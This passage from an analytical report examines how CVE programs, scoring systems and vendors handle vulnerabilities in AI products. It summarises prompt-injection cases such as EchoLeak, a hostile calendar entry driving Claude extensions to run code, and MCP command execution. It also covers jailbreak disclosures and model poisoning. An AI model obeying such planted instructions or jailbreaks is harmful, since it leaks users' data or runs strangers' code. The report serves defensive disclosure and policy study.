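Suppliers also write their own policies. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, assigns IDs only for exploitable and important security vulnerabilities, mainly in software it distributes. It generally reserves no IDs for problems on its servers, and sends jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour to a separate channel. If OpenAI ran the mail assistant entirely on its own servers, even a successful demonstration would probably not get an ID from it.

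Hosted products are eligible, since the rulebook has a special tag for vulnerabilities in hosted services, but assigning a CVE ID is only a "should", not a requirement. In June 2024, Microsoft used this discretion to start publishing CVE records for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services, even when customers didn't need to take any action.

### Models or the applications around them

This leaves open whether a model can have its own CVE ID. In spring 2024, members of the CVE Board, which governs the program, spent part of a day applying the draft of version 4.0 to examples of AI "vulnerabilities". According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for April, they found no reason not to assign IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models.

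The follow-up meetings grew into the CVE AI Working Group. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for August list the group's early questions. Members asked whether poor output counts as a vulnerability, whether using a product trained on medical conditions for business decisions counts as one, and how a record should name the affected version of a service that changes every day.

By October 2024 the group had answered some of this. Poor responses do not get CVE IDs. A model that writes insecure code was a harder case because it also writes secure code, and assessing it might require statistics. A model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy could warrant an ID, but the group noted that developers are generally not specific about what their models will refuse to generate. This vagueness makes a policy-based test hard to apply and favours the developer.

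A year later, the group's emphasis had shifted towards applications. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October describe a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The playbook covered prompt injection and deserialisation bugs, in which loading a model file can run an attacker's code. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

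The playbook does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. In October 2025 the Board was still discussing whether to issue it as a white paper or a blog post. Neither the summaries of the CNA workshop three weeks later nor the notes from a forum on AI and vulnerability discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held in July mention it. The group had been drafting guidance since at least January 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month. In the meantime, CNAs have to apply the general rules. Another set of the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* records that the Board passed a suggestion to the AI group and the wider body of CNAs to encourage stronger evidence in edge cases, including evidence of exploitability. If CNAs adopted it, step 4 would be even harder to satisfy for reports of undemonstrated design hazards.

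NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for keeping models off the list. A model, in this view, is a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. NVIDIA sorts most proposed model CVEs into flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data or misreading adversarial inputs. Only the surrounding software clearly belongs on the CVE list. NVIDIA would have CNAs ask two questions about a model:

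- Has it failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users to find and repair it?

NVIDIA argues that both answers are no in almost all cases. Its one exception is a model whose training data someone deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. The poisoned file is a distinct object that people can track and remove.

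NVIDIA's main analogy is blind SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands through a carelessly written website and extracts secrets one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the website. But databases give programmers a dependable way to keep data apart from commands, which language models lack. Under rule 4.2.14, that difference could determine how many IDs are assigned. If there is a safe way to use the model, as with an approval step in the mail assistant, each application that uses it unsafely should have its own ID, which is NVIDIA's position. If a task requires the model to act on strangers' text without supervision, there may be no safe way, and the rule then suggests a single ID for the shared cause.

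NVIDIA's paraphrase of the CVE definition also omits the clause on security policy, which the working group relied on when it left open the possibility of assigning CVE IDs to models. The CVE rules do not require an ID to lead to a repair.

Some evidence supports the opposing case. Apple's repair of Face ID shows that the fix is sometimes in the model. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* adds that without shared identifiers, each researcher describes the same problem differently, which makes it harder to write detections or set repair deadlines. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* likewise calls for AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program. Zafran and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, and neither offers data on the point.

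NVIDIA's question about uniqueness seems right, but the answer varies more than NVIDIA suggests. A separate CVE ID for each language model would add nothing to CWE-1427 if they all follow instructions in untrusted text to about the same degree. But when one release leaks its users' data on request and the next does not, an ID for the first would help anyone still running it.

### What is on the list so far

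Existing CVE records give some idea of how CNAs have decided in practice. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of several AI agents to examine about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The system followed an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent proposes a label and another criticises it. It classified each CVE as unrelated to AI, a traditional vulnerability in the AI supply chain (such as a bug in a machine-learning library), or adversarial AI. It then matched the adversarial CVEs to the attack types in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

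About 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Traditional supply chain vulnerabilities made up 1.05% of the total and adversarial ones 0.52%, or fewer than 700 in about five years. Disclosures with adversarial implications increased from 2024, but some categories in NIST's taxonomy still had few. Maugeri recommends that future work also use full advisories and related CWE entries, since many CVE descriptions lack detail. A short description can omit AI's role, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

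The two-to-one ratio gives the working group and NVIDIA only weak support, even though it shows that most AI-related records concern ordinary software. CNAs assign CVE IDs only to what they already regard as a vulnerability, so a CNA that believes models cannot have vulnerabilities will produce no records of model vulnerabilities. The small adversarial share reflects those decisions as much as how often models fail.

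## How vulnerability records show that no attack is known

On 13 February 2025, GitLab published the record for CVE-2024-3303, the prompt injection that could expose a private issue. About six hours later, CISA added the entry "Exploitation: none". On 25 August 2026, Amazon published CVE-2026-78379, which concerns Strands Agents Tools, a set of components for AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions, such as running code). One component asks a person for consent before it runs code, but a crafted prompt could bypass this step. CISA again entered "Exploitation: none" in the record.

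Both companies agreed that a vulnerability existed, assigned an ID and released a fix, although nobody had reported an attack. Ordinary software practice thus separates whether a vulnerability exists from whether anyone is exploiting it. Four tools address exploitation: a field in the SSVC decision system, a metric in CVSS, the EPSS forecast, and CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

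A record can be marked "None" even if someone has made the attack work. The copy of GitLab's record in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* links to the finder's bug bounty report. The link is tagged "exploit", and only people with permission can open it. The finder had probably shown GitLab a working attack in private.

### SSVC

SSVC stands for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. It is a decision tree, so it produces a recommended action instead of a score. In its guide, CISA (2022) gives three values for exploitation:

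- *None*: there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept.
- *Public proof of concept*: a demonstration is publicly available, or the vulnerability has a well-known method of exploitation.
- *Active*: there is reliable public evidence that real attackers have used an exploit.

The tree then asks whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether success gives partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being. For both the GitLab and the Amazon vulnerability, CISA answered that attackers could not reliably automate the attack and that the impact was total. The recommended action then depends on the two remaining answers:

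| Exploitation | Low importance | Medium importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | Track | Attend | Act |

"Track" and "Track*" both mean patching on the normal schedule, though "Track*" calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" means patching sooner, and "Act" means patching as soon as possible. An organisation that depends heavily on GitLab could therefore leave CVE-2024-3303 for its next routine update, but would have to patch it sooner if somebody published a demonstration of an attack.

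Analysts can record "none" for exploitation on very little evidence. CISA's guide does not offer "unknown" as an option and tells analysts to pick the most reasonable assumption. According to CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, the answer is "none" if an adequate search for exploit code finds nothing. The timestamps in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from a public vulnerability database, show that CISA recorded "none" for the Amazon vulnerability 14 minutes after publication, when attackers who learned of it from the record had hardly had time to try exploiting it. CISA tells analysts to timestamp their answers because the state of exploitation changes.

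The "well-known method" condition is hard to apply to prompt injection. CERT/CC lists types of weakness that could automatically count as having a public proof of concept, including SQL injection and command injection, because the methods and tools are familiar. Prompt injection (CWE-1427) is not on the list. Leaving it off is defensible because, although the general method is well known, wording that controls one model may do nothing to another. Still, the choice of label can matter more than it should. Amazon's record lists CWE-1427 as the weakness and "command injection" as the form an attack would take. If Amazon had listed command injection as the weakness too, CISA could have entered "public proof of concept" without any new evidence.

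### Exploit Maturity in CVSS 4.0

Exploit Maturity is an optional metric in the current version of CVSS, which is owned by FIRST, an association of security teams. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, defines three values for the metric: Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported. If nobody sets the metric, the score is calculated as if the value were Attacked, the worst case.

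FIRST expects the organisation that uses the product to set Exploit Maturity, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) doesn't set it for them. Most people therefore see a score calculated as if the vulnerability were under attack. Amazon's vulnerability is scored 9.2, or "critical", with Exploit Maturity undefined, and the same record contains CISA's "none". The two entries don't contradict each other, but a reader who looks only at the 9.2 would not guess that CISA had entered "none". According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, only 3 to 5% of CVEs have known exploits.

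One of that guide's examples shows how much the metric can change a score. The vulnerability gives an attacker full control of a device, but only if the attacker is on a neighbouring network, defeats an extra defence, already has high privileges and gets a user to take an active step.

CVSS 4.0 sorts its metrics into six groups and gives each group a level, where 0 is the most severe. Exploit Maturity is its own group, with the levels Attacked (0), Proof-of-Concept (1) and Unreported (2). FIRST derived a score for each combination of levels from experts' comparisons, and the calculator makes a small deduction from that score for details within the groups.

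| Exploit Maturity | Levels of the six groups | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, or not defined | 2, 1, 0, 2, **0**, 0 | 5.4 | Medium |
| Unreported | 2, 1, 0, 2, **2**, 0 | 2.0 | Low |

The score falls by 3.4 points although nothing about the device has changed. The guide's figures show a larger fall, from 9.3 to 2.0, because they include the effect of the four obstacles. The size of the fall depends on the other metrics. In another of the guide's examples, where defences already limit the damage, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.1.

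CVSS and SSVC also define their categories differently. Under CVSS, a vulnerability counts as Attacked if someone has reported even an unsuccessful attempt, or if a toolkit that simplifies the attack exists. Under SSVC, a toolkit with no known victims counts as a public proof of concept. An analyst who copies values from one system to the other will therefore sometimes get them wrong.

### EPSS and the known-exploited list

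SSVC and CVSS describe a vulnerability's current state, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. According to documentation from the security company Minimus, EPSS uses signals such as available exploit code and attackers' interest, so a vulnerability can have a high EPSS score while its SSVC exploitation status is still "none". If the forecasts are well calibrated, attackers will exploit about 30 of every 100 vulnerabilities with a score of 30% within that period. The score does not measure how severe the consequences would be.

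CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is the simplest of the four, because a CVE ID is either listed or not. Attackers have used every vulnerability it lists. Some laws also impose duties when a vulnerability is being actively exploited. A reader can infer little from a CVE ID's absence, because unlisted vulnerabilities range from theoretical worries to those with a published exploit that nobody has yet caught an attacker using.

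The security company Expel used both sources in a 2026 review of more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products. Two vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had EPSS scores of 30.23% and 0.97%. One in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, scored 99.84% and had been in CISA's catalogue since March. Expel attributes the Langflow vulnerability to missing authentication, an ordinary software fault that an attacker can exploit without misleading a model.

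Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of AI-related CVEs, which is close to FIRST's figure for all software. The percentage is less reliable than it looks because Expel counts vendors' demonstrations and EPSS scores as evidence, which mixes attacks with forecasts of attacks. It may also partly reflect where Expel stopped counting, since nine of the ten products in its table have exactly three CVEs with such evidence, and Expel chose to profile three CVEs for each of those products.

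At a forum that the CVE Program held on 30 July 2026, Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number that attackers use. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record shows that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first. Participants also said that AI tools had greatly increased the number of reports they received, in some cases tenfold or more, which makes information about exploitation more valuable.

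Chris Nims of the bank Capital One was less interested in ranking vulnerabilities, arguing that engineers can take longer to decide whether one is exploitable than to fix it. His reasoning applies well to coding errors, but not to a design hazard that nobody at the company can fix.

### Where a language model breaks the assumptions

These instruments rely on a product staying the same until its maker releases a new version. They work well for GitLab's 2025 record because every affected release has a fixed number. But the maker of a hosted model can change it without changing the version number of the application that uses it. An attack that worked on Monday may then fail on Tuesday, or the reverse, and the entry "none" or "public proof of concept" would stay the same.

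CVE-2025-36730, a record from October 2025, concerns Windsurf, a code editor that could follow instructions hidden in a file name. The description gives both the editor's version, 1.10.7, and the model in use, SWE-1. But the structured field that scanning software reads contains only the editor's version, so someone running that version with a different model would get the same warning.

Another assumption is that an exploit behaves the same way each time. Suppose a hostile email has an independent 1% chance of taking control of the mail assistant on each attempt. A tester who sends it ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no successful attack and may report that the product is safe. An attacker who sends it to 300 customers has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

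Older versions of CVSS could record part of this. As CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* shows, they distinguished between exploit code that a skilled attacker had to adjust, code that worked in most situations, and code that worked in every situation. Version 4.0 dropped those distinctions, which would have been useful for scoring language models. SSVC partly keeps the idea in its impact question, where an attack with a low chance of gaining total control counts as only "partial" if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts. An attacker can easily send many emails, so the attack on the mail assistant would still count as "total" if success gave full control.

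SSVC's recommendations also depend on there being something to install, since they are mostly about how soon to install it. Where no patch exists, CISA allows for a workaround, but rates it as difficult if it reduces a system's function below what is normally acceptable. Switching off the mail assistant's ability to send mail might well do that. None of this affects the priority in CISA's tree, so an organisation can get the result "Act" even when it has no good option.

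Finally, exploitation is marked "active" only if somebody notices it. GitLab published CVE-2026-96893 in October 2026 after one of its employees found the flaw. It could have let one user plant instructions that made an AI agent run commands attributed to other users. GCVE also shows "Exploitation: none" for this record. That may well be right, but such an attack would be as easy to miss as mail that the assistant sends on a stranger's orders. EPSS forecasts are based on observed attacks, so they are probably too low for attacks that people rarely detect.

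The instruments are still useful for AI products. They work for the GitLab and Amazon vulnerabilities because each company could change the software around the model and give the repaired version a number. They work worst when the fault is in the model's own behaviour.

### Realistic exposure and the frontier AI pilot

The CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies requires more than a claim that a vulnerability exists, but does not require that anyone has exploited it. It covers vulnerabilities that AI finds in software, not vulnerabilities in AI models, and will run for six months before a formal review. Participating companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and give the affected versions as precisely as they can. If the supplier is not a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), a participating company can assign a CVE ID after 72 hours unless another CNA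 has already done so.

They must also consider where people actually use the product. Sometimes an installation in which untrusted input reaches the faulty code is technically possible, but the supplier doesn't support it or it has no meaningful security relevance in practice. In that case the company must not assign an ID. The pilot's suggested prompts for an AI model include the question of whether an environment that permits the attack is "guaranteed or even likely".

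The test is whether strangers can realistically reach the vulnerability, not whether an attack has occurred. A vulnerability recorded as "Exploitation: none" can therefore pass, and a clever laboratory demonstration can fail. The mail assistant would pass easily because customers buy it to read email from strangers. A warning about every classifier trained by gradient descent would do worse, since many classifiers never receive input from an attacker.

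The test seems sensible to borrow for weaknesses in AI systems, because a reviewer can answer it from how people use a product, before anyone builds an exploit. The demand for reproducible evidence is harder to apply to AI systems. For a model whose output varies, a useful report would have to give the number of attempts and successes, the model's name, and the date of testing.

Even then, the result has to be recorded somewhere. EPSS scores and CISA's catalogue are tied to CVE IDs, and the SSVC entries for GitLab and Amazon appear inside CVE records. If the mail company refuses to assign an ID and no other CNA assigns one, the weakness has no public record where anyone could enter "Exploitation: none". A customer who searches for the assistant will find nothing, just as they would if nobody had found a weakness in it.

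## When a developer says the reported behaviour is intended

A working exploit is evidently not always enough to make a developer accept a report. In early 2026 Anthropic declined to treat two reports about its agent software as vulnerabilities, although both finders had demonstrated attacks. By contrast, Microsoft published a CVE record in June 2025 for a weakness in its Copilot assistant without knowing of an attack on any customer.

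A developer may decline a report by calling the behaviour *intended*, meaning that the software does what its designers wanted, or by calling the report *outside the threat model*. A threat model sets out which attackers and attacks a developer commits to defend against, so a weakness outside it can still be real. Developers often justify either answer by saying that the user consented when they installed the tool and allowed it to act.

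### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers a worker's questions by searching the worker's mail and documents and passing relevant text to a language model. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could abuse this with a single email. Copilot could follow instructions in the email and send private data to the outsider without the worker clicking on anything. Aim Labs named the weakness EchoLeak.

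Microsoft finished its repair in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The record republished by GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April and also made it public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the weakness and that customers didn't need to do anything.

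Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, on the assumption that the damage stays within Copilot and that the attacker can read data but not alter it. Microsoft also marked the exploit as "unproven", even though Aim Labs had found the weakness with a new exploitation technique.

Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a vulnerability with a fix, although it could have called it a known limitation of such assistants. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) described it as a variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Those products all combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Language models still follow instructions in untrusted text, so Microsoft presumably blocked one route and left the underlying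 cause in place. It didn't need a complete fix to treat EchoLeak as a vulnerability.

### Two reports that Anthropic declined

On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. These extensions connect Anthropic's Claude model to other services and programs, and they run with full access to the user's computer. LayerX's researchers put instructions in a calendar entry and then asked Claude, in vague terms, to deal with their latest events. Claude read the entry and used a second extension to download and run code. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

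Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that a victim must have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". LayerX stressed that no confirmation prompt appeared, but did not mention this permission. Both accounts can be true, since the user's earlier choice would explain the missing prompt. According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic did not dispute the facts, and the disagreement was over who should have made the settings safe.

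LayerX rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum. That seems too high, because under CVSS version 3 a flaw can score 10.0 only if exploiting it requires no user interaction, and this attack began with a user's request. LayerX wrote that the flaw appeared to be unfixed at the time of publication.

The other report concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI agents to tools. In the protocol's local mode, stdio, the agent's software starts a tool by running a command on the same computer. The security company OX Security found that the official programming libraries run any command they receive. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* adds that the command ran even when it didn't start a working tool. This does little harm if only the computer's owner can choose the command. But some applications let visitors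 to a web page supply it, so a stranger could run commands on the application's server.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's own security tool, dates OX's first contact with Anthropic to 7 January 2026. Anthropic answered that the behaviour was an explicit part of how stdio works and that "this design does represent a secure default". OX published in mid-April. By then, according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, it had run commands on six live services and placed a malicious test tool in 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces.

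The 7,374 public servers that OX confirmed as vulnerable are better evidence of how many people were exposed than the figure of 150 million downloads. That figure appears to come from adding 73 million downloads of Anthropic's Python library to 57 million and 22 million downloads of two projects that depend on it, so one installation may count twice.

Anthropic changed its written guidance after OX's first report and now advises caution with stdio tools, but it did not change the protocol's design before OX published. Applications built on MCP received their own CVE IDs. This fits the CVE rule that each product gets an ID if the shared component can be used safely.

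### What the user agreed to

The core of Anthropic's position is sound. A terminal program runs any command its owner types, and nobody calls that a vulnerability. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* applies the same reasoning to local tools, because a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Stdio also opens no network connection that strangers could reach, which may be part of what Anthropic meant by a secure default. A library also cannot easily tell good commands from bad ones, because programmers legitimately use it to start many kinds of programs.

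However, a user who lets a tool run code has not agreed to let strangers choose the code. Microsoft could have made the consent argument about EchoLeak too, since the companies that bought Copilot had allowed it to read their mail, but they had not agreed to let it follow instructions from anyone who emailed them. The same is true of the mail assistant's customers.

LayerX argued that, without "explicit, informed user consent at minimum once", calendar data should never reach a program that can run code. Anthropic could reply that the user did consent once, by allowing the tools to run without prompts. They would then disagree only about whether that consent was informed. Someone who grants that permission is probably thinking of their own requests, not of a calendar invitation from a stranger.

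A user's consent can also become outdated when a tool changes. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that an approved tool can often gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval. In one demonstration it cites, a malicious tool showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. It then got the user's software to expose WhatsApp messages without notice or approval.

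Anthropic lists "prompt fatigue mitigation" among the protections in Claude Code, its coding agent, so it evidently doesn't expect people to weigh every request carefully. The same list includes a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach and so protects people who have stopped reading the prompts.

The finders argue that a default most users cannot judge is itself a flaw. This argument fits the LayerX case badly. If Anthropic's description is right, Claude asked before running these tools unless the user had told it not to, so the dangerous setting LayerX found was not the default.

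The argument works better against MCP, because the official libraries run any command by default. Programmers have to judge that default, and OX answers that "developers are not security engineers". OX made more than 30 private reports, which suggest that many programmers misjudged the danger. The reports don't show how common the mistake is, because more than 32,000 code repositories depend on the protocol's libraries and nothing suggests that OX chose which ones to examine at random.

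Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, had done roughly what Anthropic expects of developers by permitting only certain commands and stripping out special characters. OX bypassed the filter in a single step. flyingpenguin takes this as proof that application developers cannot carry the responsibility. But the bypass also counts against one of OX's own remedies, a list of permitted commands inside the official libraries. Such lists can have gaps wherever they are implemented, and OX also bypassed one in a product called Upsonic.

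OX's better proposal was to make programmers set a switch before the library accepts commands with parts that can vary. Programmers could still do everything they do now, though existing applications would need a small change. Anyone who set the switch would have knowingly accepted the danger, which would make Anthropic's appeal to consent much stronger.

Rival products are another guide to what users can reasonably expect. In September 2025 the security company FireTail told Google that its Gemini assistant would read invisible characters in a calendar invitation. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni showed that Gemini could then give the user a false organiser and a false meeting link, even if the user had not accepted the invitation. Google reportedly dismissed this as social engineering, meaning a trick played on a person. The public accounts of Google's reply seem to come from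 FireTail, so they are weak evidence of its reasoning.

FireTail's comparison of products is more useful. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters effectively, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. If several competitors can filter out text that no human reader can see, it is hard to argue that users should guard against it themselves. Amazon has also published advice for developers, in Dranch's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. No comparable filter exists for ordinary prompt injection, so the comparison is not evidence that Anthropic could have made Claude ignore a hostile calendar entry. Anthropic could still have required the user's approval before a calendar entry could cause code to run.

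### Who carries the risk

A developer that accepts a report normally pays for the repair. If it instead calls the behaviour intended, other people have to do the work of avoiding harm, including some who never made the choice that supposedly justifies leaving that work to them.

| Case | What the people at risk had agreed to | Who had to act after publication |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Using Copilot, which could read their mail and files | Nobody outside Microsoft |
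| Claude Desktop Extensions | Installing the tools and, according to Anthropic, letting them run without prompts | Each user |
| MCP on a programmer's own computer | Starting the tool | The programmer |
| MCP inside an online service | Using the service | The company running the service |

Customers of an online service may not know that it uses MCP, and no one asked them to approve a command, so the consent argument doesn't apply to them. At most, it can show that the company running the service was careless, which doesn't help customers after a stranger copies their data.

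In the replies that OX collected, developers pass responsibility from one to another, leaving the risk with people who cannot pass it on. FastMCP, which makes a library for building MCP tools, said it was following the protocol's specification. LangChain, which makes a framework for AI agents, said application authors must check input from untrusted sources. Cursor, which makes a code editor, pointed out that its users must click to accept a change to the relevant file. flyingpenguin treats Google's reply about its Gemini command-line tool as the same answer, but Google called the matter a "known issue" with no fix planned soon, which is closer to admitting a weakness.

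Microsoft may have accepted EchoLeak as a vulnerability partly because it runs Copilot on its own servers and could fix it for every customer at once. Stricter MCP libraries, by contrast, would have broken some applications that other people maintain. Three cases are too few to conclude that ease of repair determines whether developers call a weakness intended, but a company has an obvious motive to do so when the weakness is hard to fix.

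Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, wants a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each layer of an AI tool. Such a model would at least make the phrase "outside the threat model" useful to customers. If the mail company announced that it did not defend against hostile messages unless the customer switched on approval, a bank could refuse to buy the assistant or insist on that setting. Customers can't make that choice if outsiders first learn about the threat model from a rejected report. The MCP project does better because it publishes its trust assumptions and states that stdio "is not a sandbox".

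### Whether "intended" ends the embargo

If the developer plans no fix, an embargo keeps customers uninformed without benefiting them. A developer also cannot easily claim both that a behaviour is intended and that describing it would be dangerous. According to OX, Anthropic did not object when OX announced that it would publish. In its policy, the MCP project similarly reserves private reports for vulnerabilities and tells people to file certain out-of-scope problems, such as one local program crashing another, as regular issues.

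Other developers may still need time. OX published about three months after first contacting Anthropic, and used private reports to get individual projects to protect themselves. Its table of affected products has ten entries, two of which share a CVE ID. At publication, it listed three as patched, six as only reported and one as carrying a warning. The six included the code editor Windsurf, which could be attacked without any action by the user. Although Anthropic's refusal meant there was no reason to keep waiting for it, OX still had reason to give Windsurf more time. But publishing also had a benefit, because anyone running the unpatched products could immediately use OX's advice to block public access and run MCP services in a sandbox.

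The label also determines who coordinates disclosure. The MCP project has a sensible procedure for weaknesses that several of its libraries share. Once the maintainers accept that something is a defect, they work out which libraries are affected and release fixes and warnings together. Because Anthropic regarded the stdio behaviour as intended, OX had to approach the affected projects itself, and it could not know about all of them.

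A developer's refusal to fix a weakness does not justify publishing every detail of it. LayerX published the contents of its calendar entry, but users only needed to know not to combine a calendar connection with a tool that can run code. Someone who finds a hazard in the mail assistant could publish a warning about unsupervised sending as soon as the company calls the behaviour intended, and withhold any working attack.

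## Whether to publish jailbreaks

A public warning about the mail assistant can easily leave out the attack. That is harder with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are a few paragraphs of ordinary prose, so a clear explanation of why one works is close to a set of instructions. The people at risk also differ. Prompt injection harms the customer, but the person who types a jailbreak is usually the attacker, and the people harmed by the model's answer may never have used the product.

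### What CERT/CC told the public

In 2025 CERT/CC published two notes that treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. It contacted developers before publishing, and both notes named the affected services, whereas its 2020 note on gradient descent had listed no vendors. Neither 2025 note lists a CVE ID.

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that Dave Kuszmar reported. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the prompt, displayed a message that the prompt violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. One safeguard evidently detected the prompt but could not stop the model from replying.

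According to CERT/CC, OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak by the time the note appeared. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the finder and said the company was trying to make its models more robust while keeping them useful. CERT/CC printed this reply in the body of the note, but the vendor section lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and records no statement, so anyone who read only that section would not learn of the mitigation.

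The second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), appeared on 25 April. Kuszmar had reported one of the jailbreaks, which he called "Inception", and Jacob Liddle the other. Inception affected eight services and Liddle's affected seven of the same eight. Almost the same wording worked on all of them, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness in many popular AI systems. The developers did not all get the same warning:

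| Developer | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | – |

Microsoft's missing entry is odd, since its Copilot assistant is on both lists of affected services. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it didn't name them. A business that used one of these models could not learn from the note whether its supplier had done anything.

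DeepSeek argued that the finding was a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability", because the model had made up the internal details it appeared to reveal. CERT/CC accordingly lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one jailbreak, although the same document includes DeepSeek in its list of affected services. DeepSeek's argument is a good response to a report of leaked data, but not to the complaint that the model's safeguards failed. DeepSeek concedes that failure by calling the finding a jailbreak, and a failure of safeguards is enough to meet CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability.

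CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but thought their reach across so many services increased the risk. It did not publish the prompts for any of the jailbreaks. The ChatGPT note does give the order of the steps and the conditions under which CERT/CC had most success. It is hard to see which defender needed these details, since OpenAI could get them privately and customers can't retrain the model. The April note describes each method in only two or three sentences, which was sensible when so few developers had confirmed a fix.

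### Decisions from 2023 and 2024

Before these notes, researchers mostly decided for themselves what to publish and recorded their reasons in short ethics or disclosure statements. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues presented an automated way to attack language models. They told the companies that hosted the large closed models about the attack, then published the method in full. They expected the printed examples to stop working, but did not know whether anyone could solve the underlying problem.

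Zou and colleagues defended publishing their jailbreak method mainly by arguing that secrecy would achieve little. The method was easy to implement, similar ones had already been published, and any dedicated team would eventually have found it. Because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, the researchers judged the added harm to be small "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as people gave language models more power to act on their own.

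In April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak that exploits how much text newer models can read at once. It had already briefed other AI developers in confidence and added some mitigations to its own systems. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) gives four reasons for publishing. Wider knowledge would speed up a solution, and Anthropic wanted developers to get used to sharing such findings. The attack was also so simple that others would probably soon discover it. Finally, Anthropic did not think that the models of the time posed "truly catastrophic risks", but future ones might, so it was better to work on the problem early.

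*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of weakness, one that was easier to repair. The researchers found a way to copy the last layer of a commercial language model by sending it ordinary queries. This layer is the table of numbers that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next word. They extracted the whole layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20. They got OpenAI's approval beforehand, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. By publication, OpenAI and Google had both changed their services to make the attack harder.

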